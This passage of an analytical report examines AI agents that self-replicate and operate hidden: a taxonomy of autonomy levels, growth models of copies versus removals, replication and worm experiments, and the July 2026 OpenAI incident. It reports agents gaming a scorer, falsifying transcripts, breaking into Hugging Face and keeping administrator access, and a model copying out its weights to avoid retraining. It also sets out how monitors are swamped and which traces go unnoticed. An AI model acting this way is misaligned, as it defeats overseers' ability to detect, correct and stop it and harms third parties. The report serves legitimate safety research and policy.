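Qu and colleagues sort these abilities into four levels and call an agent at the top level "self-sovereign".

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a person supplies | Ending the process or cancelling its passwords |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend money, and cover its own costs | Closing the server or account it runs on |
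| 3. Replication-persistent | Set up copies on other machines and pass on its keys, instructions and memory | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own code and strategy, test the changes and keep those that work | Action by several organisations, since no single one controls it |

The morning assistant is at level 1, no matter how many years it runs. A level 2 agent could have plenty of money and still disappear when one hosting company closes its account. A level 3 agent avoids this weakness because it can lose any one machine and keep running. A level 4 agent can also adapt when websites change their rules, defenders respond and old ways of earning money stop working.

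The levels place money before replication, but an agent could reach them in a different order. An agent that runs on stolen machines can replicate without earning anything. An agent's independence also depends on how its creator arranges the money. If all the copies share one wallet, the creator can empty it to stop them from paying their bills, but can't do this if each copy has its own wallet. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to come first because they let the creator take a profit.

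They discuss the objection that economic self-sufficiency is too hard. They accept this for the near term and say it explains why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time. The argument that occasional profit is enough is more convincing for an agent made of text files, because a server shuts down when nobody pays for it, while a few pages of notes can sit in free storage for months until something starts the agent again.

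Another objection is that cloud companies and governments could prevent such agents by controlling the infrastructure. Qu and colleagues answer that this would affect how common the agents are but not whether they exist. Even if that is true, a handful of agents that can barely pay for themselves is a much smaller problem than thousands, and pressure from hosts and payment companies could keep the number small.

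### Replacing copies that people remove

For level 3, Qu and colleagues give a simple condition:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).

Persistence becomes practical when new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. A small model of population growth, with illustrative figures, shows how much depends on the gap between these rates.

Suppose each copy makes 0.3 new copies a day on average, or one every 80 hours, and people remove copies at a rate of 0.2 per copy per day, so a copy lasts five days on average. The number of copies then grows by 0.1 per copy per day and doubles in about 7 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.1). Ten copies become about 200 in a month.

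If removals increase to 0.35 per copy per day, the number of copies falls by about 5% a day and halves in about 14 days. After a month, ten copies have become two, on average. Defenders therefore need to keep the removal rate above the copying rate, which they can do without finding every copy quickly. This is harder if copies run for some time before anyone notices them.

Averages are misleading while there are only a few copies, because the first one may be removed before it has made another. Let *p* be the probability that all the descendants of a single copy eventually die out, along with the copy itself. At the original rates, the next thing to happen to the copy is removal with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and copying with probability 0.6. In the second case there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability *p*². So

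*p* = 0.4 + 0.6*p*².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies when the population grows on average. A population that starts from one copy therefore has a two-in-three chance of dying out, even though copying is faster than removal. This chance equals the removal rate divided by the copying rate, here 0.2 ÷ 0.3. For a population that starts from ten copies, it is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%.

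The average also understates how large the successful cases become. Starting from one copy, the average after 30 days is about 20 copies, but by then roughly 66% of cases have died out and the remaining 34% average 58 copies each. So a few failed attempts would be weak evidence that an agent cannot spread.

The model assumes that both rates stay constant, that copies succeed or fail independently, and that there are always more machines to run on and enough money to pay for them. These assumptions would not hold for long. Growth would slow as easy targets run out and defenders learn, though an agent at level 4 could also learn, which might speed growth up.

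The least realistic assumption is probably that copies fail independently. Suppose all the copies rent their model from the same company, and each day there is a 5% chance that the company recognises them and cuts them all off. The chance that they still have access after 30 days is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, whether there are ten copies or ten thousand. Agents that carry their own weights, or rent from many companies, are less vulnerable to this.

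Criminals have shown that they can replace ordinary software faster than authorities can remove it. Kimwolf is a botnet, a network of infected devices that its operators control remotely. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that authorities seized its infrastructure in March 2026 and made an arrest in May, but a new version had been running since February. The case shows that a seizure and an arrest may not be enough when replacements are already being prepared. However, people rebuilt Kimwolf, so it does not show that an AI system could do the same.

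### Tests in which the agent already had access

The earliest replication experiments tested only whether a system could make a working copy of itself. They did not require it to break into another computer. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves without human help. Air and colleagues report a 70% success rate for one of these systems, built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It had direct access to the copy's destination, and the software around the model was simple.

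An earlier Fudan study, from December 2024, claimed that AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of that study, accepted that the system had copied its weights and surrounding software and adjusted its approach after errors. But the system did not meet METR's standard for autonomous replication and adaptation. System administrators routinely copy files between locations they can already access, and it would be surprising if agents that can maintain software could not learn to do the same.

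Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the problem more carefully in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in April 2025. The tasks cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, setting up a copy on new hardware and staying there for long periods. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Black and colleagues concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

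AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that leading models were good at obtaining computing resources, for example by navigating a hosting company's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto those resources and keep their access, which are the steps that matter for persistence. AISI also warned that a model could pass every task separately and still fail at the whole sequence. Its overall measure of replication ability nevertheless rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

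While these results concern ability, a different group of researchers in Shanghai tested whether agents were inclined to replicate. They gave agents access to a cluster, a group of machines under shared management software, and put them under pressure, including the threat of termination. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models attempted to replicate. With that kind of access, starting another copy can take a single ordinary command, and some of the pressure came from the work itself, to which an extra copy may be a sensible response. The result is better evidence of what an agent does with generous permissions than of whether it would seek out other machines to run on.

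Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even as models became more capable of it.

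### Palisade's break-in tests

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested whether an agent could both break into a named server and install a working AI model there, along with the agent software and its instructions. The agent received a single instruction to do this and no further help. A run counted as successful if the installed model answered a request.

| Agent | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
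|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 19% | 7% |

Claude was not copying itself in the runs that produced the 81% figure favoured by news reports. It could not reach its own weights, which were on its developer's servers, so it installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The result shows how well a leading model can spread an AI system, but only the lower figures, for the Qwen models, describe a system copying its own weights.

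Refusals also matter. GPT-5.4 declined 46 of its 82 runs. Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and affected by the wording of the request. Refusals therefore offer some protection against a careless user but little against a determined one. Anyone with an open-weight model can also retrain it to refuse less.

Models improved sharply over a single year. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and GPT-5 never succeeded. One outside expert told Live Science that this trajectory was the new development.

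Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model started on a machine in Canada and spread to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It had to find a different weakness on each new machine. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first step to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

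At those rates, only about one chain in a thousand would get through all three steps if each copy had a single attempt. But a real agent could try again. If each attempt took an hour and succeeded 6% of the time, a copy that kept trying would make more than one new copy a day on average, well above the 0.3 in the growth example. This assumes that it never runs out of suitable targets, so the copying rate for such an agent would depend mainly on how many poorly protected machines with the right chips it could find, which the tests did not measure.

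The targets were easy to break into. Palisade gave each one a single simple weakness, left out the defences a real company would have, and stored the passwords the agent needed where it could find them. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* criticised the test environments as too soft. Air and colleagues acknowledge the simplifications and say their contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. The criticism was strong in May but is somewhat weaker now that an agent running on OpenAI models has entered Hugging Face's real systems.

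### Worms that run on the machines they infect

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Most worms carry fixed instructions, so they fail when they reach a system their author did not foresee. In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow described a prototype worm that uses an open-weight model to work out how to proceed on each new machine. Jack Clark explained in the newsletter *Import AI* that the worm runs this model on the processors of the computers it has infected.

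This design meets several requirements. The worm does not need to pay for a model, each machine it takes over adds to the hardware it can use, and no company can cut it off by closing an account.

The agents also arranged for their programs to restart, though nobody had asked them to. Their assignment was to spread, and a copy that survives a restart has more time to spread. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour. An operator who reads only the assignment would not know to look for it.

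The worm was a laboratory prototype, and its makers hope it will help the world prepare for such threats, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Because they told it to spread, the study bears most directly on people who would release a worm deliberately. It also shows what would be possible if an AI agent started spreading on its own initiative.

### Household devices

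Worms of this kind still need good processors, which would confine them to a small share of the world's machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic tested whether much cheaper hardware would be enough. They did three separate things that are easy to mistake for one.

Researchers first ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. Each box held a few layers of the model and passed its results to the next, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. The researchers set this up by hand, and the model ran at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). At that speed, a thousand tokens take about 43 minutes.

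In a separate test, a small model with 9 billion parameters had to get another small model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on 8 of 9 types, including a Mac and a small computer for robotics projects. Ordinary malware has trouble running on such varied hardware because its author has to prepare for each type in advance.

The full sequence was tested only with a stronger model. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight machines in an isolated network. According to 量子位, it reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the fifth. A few pages of debugging notes left by one generation for the next raised the success rate for installing the model from 45% to as much as 84%. The notes in OpenAI's package store also passed on experience this way.

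Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), a commentary from another Chinese outlet, lists two important simplifications: the machines accepted remote commands without a password, and the first one already had the necessary program on it. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that Anthropic had removed some security steps. GLM-5.2 was also installing a model much smaller than itself. As with Palisade's 81%, the result does not show that the installed model could have continued alone.

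Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. Huxiu puts the time needed for one set-up on the television boxes at 71 to 150 hours. If every set-up works, each copy would produce between 0.34 and 0.16 new copies a day. With removals at 0.2 per copy per day, as in the growth example, the number of copies doubles in about 5 days at the fast end of this range and falls towards zero at the slow end. Small changes in set-up speed or in how often owners replace their devices could therefore determine whether such a replicator spreads.

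A copy spread over 15 boxes is also fragile unless spare boxes can take over. If each box has a 2% chance of being unplugged on a given day, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 15 will be. Having many devices could make up for this, and Kimwolf had infected more than two million at its peak. In groups of 15, those would hold about 133,000 copies, but their combined computing power would equal that of only 40 H100 chips. Renting that much would cost $100 to $160 an hour at Palisade's prices. The advantage of the infected devices is that no single owner could switch them all off.

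Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if improvement continues at its past rate. According to Huxiu, this forecast extends a trend in a general index of ability, on which small open-weight models gain about 13.7 points a year. The index does not measure success at replication, so even an accurate forecast would not establish how often a small model could complete the whole sequence.

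### The judgement of February 2026, revisited

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities that a loss of control would require, though they were improving at relevant ones such as working autonomously. Palisade's tests, the worm and Anthropic's experiments all came later, and they make it less doubtful that AI systems can copy themselves. Open-weight models can now break into a weakly protected machine, install themselves there and repeat the process, and stronger models do this far more reliably.

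The later results do not overturn the report's overall judgement, because the report was concerned with systems that nobody could bring back under control. Palisade named the targets, Anthropic left its test machines unsecured, and in each case the researchers supplied the equipment on which the first copy ran. None of these agents had to earn money to keep running or survive for weeks against people trying to remove it. The growth model suggests that surviving removal is the decisive requirement, but it is also the one with the least experimental evidence. A realistic test would need defenders who try to remove the agent, and a network sealed well enough that the researchers could be sure of removing every copy afterwards.

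## How hidden operation is concealed and how it comes to light

People can remove only the copies of an agent that they know about, so the removal rate in the growth model depends on how quickly somebody notices them. If each copy makes 0.3 new copies a day, people have to find and remove each one within about 3.3 days on average (1 ÷ 0.3), or the number of copies grows. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into another company's servers.

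An agent can go unnoticed by blending into permitted activity, by falsifying or withholding records, or by running where nobody looks. Some incidents combine these methods, but each method leaves different traces.

### Going unnoticed, and the traces that remain

An AI agent can hide forbidden work by doing it with access it legitimately has. For example, a coding agent that is allowed to start programs can start one it shouldn't, and the company's records will accurately list that program under an approved account. To detect it, someone has to pick out that entry from thousands like it.

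Automated monitors help less than their accuracy suggests. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and ten of them involve something forbidden. A monitor that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags one ordinary task in a thousand will raise about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. If staff can check only 50 of those alerts, chosen at random, they have about a 63% chance of missing all nine.

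An agent that falsifies records can usually alter only some of them. It might change the log on its own machine, but the hosting company also records computing use, and the server at the other end of a connection keeps its own log. The false record then conflicts with a true one. Withholding information leaves less evidence, because a report that omits a program looks the same as a report on a job that never involved one.

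An agent can stay hidden without erasing its traces if it runs where nobody looks. The engineer's forgotten database agent does this without any deception. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes a case that involved deception as well as neglect. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to work on tasks together, and made some of their edits under a name that imitated an administrator's.

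| Trace | Who usually holds it | What might look wrong | Why people may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing use | The host of the machine | Chips are busy when there is no scheduled job | A small job disappears in normal variation |
| Network traffic | The operator, and the company at the other end | Large transfers, or connections to unfamiliar machines | A few pages of notes produce almost no traffic |
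| Payments | The account holder, the bank and the seller | A bill for a server that nobody remembers renting | Free or stolen computing produces no bill |
| Credentials | The service that checks them | An account is active after its owner has left | Many agents may share one account |
| Logs | Whoever runs each system | Two records of the same event disagree | Somebody has to compare them |

### METR's assessment of four companies

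METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a hidden deployment would need.

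METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent could therefore start a hidden deployment as a way to complete an assignment.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR judged that monitors with access to them would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The models of the time had to work through hard problems in writing that monitors could read, so METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for those models.

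Overall, METR found that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not. It later specified that agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits depend on the company already looking, so an agent that nobody suspects has to get past only routine monitoring.

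METR also acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without a note. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies, and avoided inviting comparisons between them. Readers therefore cannot tell which company's monitoring was weakest.

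By early December 2026, there was no sign of the repeat that METR had tentatively planned for late in the year. Its autumn reviews of Anthropic were narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data but covered a different risk.

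The findings from February and March are probably out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities involved in AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident began with a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone in separate sandboxes, without internet access.

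Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole episode, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved during the main week. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
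|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note in OpenAI's package store, asking for a missing file | |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the store | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that it need not stop |
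| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents put the store out of action | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regained internet access | |
| 10 July | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th |
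| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and then told the public |

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already publicly available.

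OpenAI found 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the intended flaw. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, the records of what they did, and reject a flag obtained this way. According to Wijk and colleagues, most agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

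The attack was still serious. Agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined in.

### What the agents tried to hide

Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96, or about 7%, contained false records of the commands an agent had run. All the cases they found were small tests that were obvious to a reader, but they could not rule out having missed more careful falsification. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

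OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure, because OpenAI had supplied the transcripts in which Wijk and colleagues found false entries. Perhaps its graders and monitors read a different set of logs. The disagreement matters because anyone who uses a transcript as evidence needs an independent record to check it against if the agent could have altered it.

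The agents aimed their falsification at the automated scorer. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. In the clearest examples, agents attached bland descriptions to harmful changes at Hugging Face. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which often stated their plans outright, so a person reading it at the time would have had little trouble seeing what they were doing.

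No agent told a person what the others were doing, and in all the transcripts Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it. A few agents refused to join the attack on ethical grounds. One called it malicious activity, but its refusal did not bring the attack to anyone's attention. A large group of agents could therefore stay hidden even if some of its members were not deceptive, as long as none of them reported it.

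### How the companies found out

OpenAI's systems detected several kinds of trace. Unusual network traffic triggered an alert on 27 June, and the volume of activity in the package store caused an outage on 4 July. Agents' unusual use of credentials triggered another alert on 19 July.

The first alerts failed because of how people handled them. In June, responders correctly linked the traffic to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board, but the on-call staff let the run continue. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen such a board in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

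Even the alert on 19 July did not point to Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its systems. While investigating that break-in, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI had records of the agents and Hugging Face had records of an unidentified intruder, and it took both sets to establish that the agents were the intruder. If Hugging Face had kept the break-in secret, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover this, which is one argument for duties to report incidents.

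OpenAI used monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This fits METR's view that monitoring written reasoning can reveal a lot. But the estimate is for the system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident closely, so it may overstate what the monitors would have caught in early July.

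The incident is broadly consistent with METR's finding from the spring, although the group of 1,200 agents was not small. The agents went unnoticed while OpenAI was not looking for them, and OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it began to investigate seriously. The incident fits METR's definition of a rogue deployment only loosely, because OpenAI knew that the agents were running, though not that they were working together or what they were doing.

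### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They were not paid, but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI limited their review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the material they reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded the agents' behaviour in training, OpenAI's safeguards and the later break-in on OpenAI's own network.

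They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the main research model to see how it would behave under other conditions. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times. They estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and some agents had also communicated through other channels.

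The larger difficulty was the amount of material. The board held about 1.2 million entries, and a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

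OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators acknowledged that their wariness of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far the instructions encouraged persistence.

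None of this casts much doubt on the main events, which the two companies' records support independently. The findings about motives and deception are less certain because they depend more on the AI-assisted reading of transcripts.

### A group that outlasted its members

Many agents put their own runs at risk, which they would not be expected to do if each were trying to preserve itself. They volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or make their task impossible to complete, in order to learn how the scorer worked or to test ways of cheating. One agent agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left. When another hesitated, a fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own run was already worthless and that the results would help hundreds of others.

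The agents often had little to lose by making these sacrifices, because many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. The agent that first suggested one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its task too high. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The behaviour is therefore only weak evidence of altruistic motives, but it shows that the group's work did not depend on each member trying to keep itself running.

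On 9 July, the agent that had started the board also handed a file of its findings to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent later directed hundreds of others. A few days later, after the main week of the incident, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted some of the first group's conventions.

OpenAI wiped the first message board when it rebuilt the package store in early July, but agents had built a new one by 8 July. OpenAI says that these agents' model had been in training while the first board existed. It believes that training had reinforced the habit of improvising ways to communicate, and that this probably made it easier for the agents to think of a message board. If so, part of what carried over was in the model's weights, which deleting files does not change.

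The events of 19 July come closest to hidden persistence. Agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI noted that the agents did not need to keep a program running there, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. An investigator who looked only for agents that resisted shutdown, or for programs still running, could have missed the leftover keys and code.

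The group could lose one agent with little effect, but it was still vulnerable to losing many at once. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply, even before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

### Incidents without concealment

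Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

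The Claude models may have behaved differently from OpenAI's agents because they had different expectations. OpenAI's agents knew they were cheating and thought a scorer would check, so they had a reason to falsify their records. The Claude models had been told that their targets were part of the exercise, so they had much less to hide. If so, whether an agent conceals its actions depends heavily on whether it expects a check that it would fail.

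Anthropic was assessing its own models, though, and the four cases do not include the one at the UK's AISI, in which agents running on an Anthropic model deleted evidence of what they had done.

### Models that suspect a test

Most evidence about whether models hide things comes from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

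When a model raises the possibility of a test in 96% of cases, it is hard to measure how that suspicion affects its behaviour. Out of 500 runs, only about 20 would lack the suspicion, and those may be unusual in other ways. In the 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic could compare the runs that Claude Opus 4 called tests with those it called real, because there were plenty of both. A model that considers the possibility of a test has also not necessarily concluded that it is in one, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour in all those cases.

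According to Anthropic's own results, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect better recognition of tests. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% while voicing less suspicion, which suggests that suspicion does not explain all of the improvement.

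Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. The Claude models that broke into real systems had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs that they were not. A model that has learned to expect tests could make the same mistake without being told it is in a simulation, and treat a real company's servers as part of an exercise.

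## Why hiding is treated as a concern in itself

Governments care whether people know about AI systems, even though hiding is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to do harm. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued Opinions on AI agents. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* says users should keep both "the right to know" and the final decision over what agents do on their own. Users can hardly make that decision if they do not know there is anything to decide.

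Four arguments support treating hiding as a concern in itself. People often make them together, but they rest on different premises.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People can correct or stop only the systems they know about. Nobody responsible knows about a hidden system. | Nobody can correct or stop it. |
| Accountability | A person answers for harm only if others can trace it to them. Hiding a system removes the trace. | Nobody answers for what the system does. |
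| Delay | An agent that copies itself gets harder to remove the longer it runs. People start removing a hidden agent later. | By the time they start, removal may be impractical. |
| Records | People use records of what AI systems did to judge whether AI is safe. Concealment makes some records false or incomplete. | Some of those judgements are wrong, including judgements about other systems. |

### Correcting and stopping

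People sometimes stop systems they have never heard of. A company that cancels all its passwords every 90 days would cut off a forgotten agent after 45 days on average. An expired payment card or a replaced server can have the same effect. In July 2026, Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents before it knew whose they were.

Such measures stop a system without correcting it. To correct an agent, somebody must first identify it, then find out what it is doing wrong and change its instructions, permissions or model. Routine measures may also fail against an agent that renews its own access. The OpenAI agents that regained administrator control on 19 July could create new credentials at any time, so cancelling the old ones might not have kept them out.

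The control argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can correct a hidden system, and that people can stop one only by luck or with measures they apply to everything.

A system can also be hidden without being out of control in the usual sense. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a monitoring proposal from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. METR judged in its spring assessment that companies could have shut down a rogue deployment with a high-priority effort, but they would have had no reason to try if it had stayed hidden.

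The Institute for Security and Technology treats concealment as a serious warning sign. Its scale runs from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. The institute puts "evidence of strategic concealment" at level 4, together with widespread incidents and measurable harm.

### Who answers for a forgotten agent

An organisation can be answerable for an agent it believes it has retired. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes rogue replication as a failure of lifecycle management, the tracking of a system from its first use until its retirement. In this account, an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. The copies go on using resources and taking actions after the organisation believes it has retired them. Others can still attribute those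 actions to the organisation that first deployed the agent, although nobody there is overseeing the copies.

In such a case a court might easily find someone to hold responsible, but there would be no one to notice a problem and act before it caused harm.

One advantage of this description is that it does not depend on the agent's motive. The engineer's forgotten database agent and a copy that an agent made to avoid shutdown are both systems that somebody failed to retire. But the description fits the database agent better, because a company could retire everything in its inventory and still miss a copy that an agent had secretly made.

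Sometimes a victim knows about an attack, but nobody can trace who is behind it. In Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that investigators recognise attackers partly by their habitual tactics. If everybody uses agents and the agents all use the same tactics, investigators lose this clue.

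Hiding can also give a company a reason not to look for stray agents, if it is not liable for those it does not know about. Holding the company liable anyway would remove this incentive, but only if somebody could trace the agent back to the company. The accountability argument therefore depends more on whether people can trace an agent than on whether its operator knows about it.

### What a delay costs

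The growth model used earlier for self-replication shows how much a late start matters. Suppose again that each copy makes 0.3 new copies a day and that people remove copies at a rate of 0.2 per copy per day once they start looking. If one copy runs undisturbed for *d* days before removals begin, the expected number of copies after 30 days is

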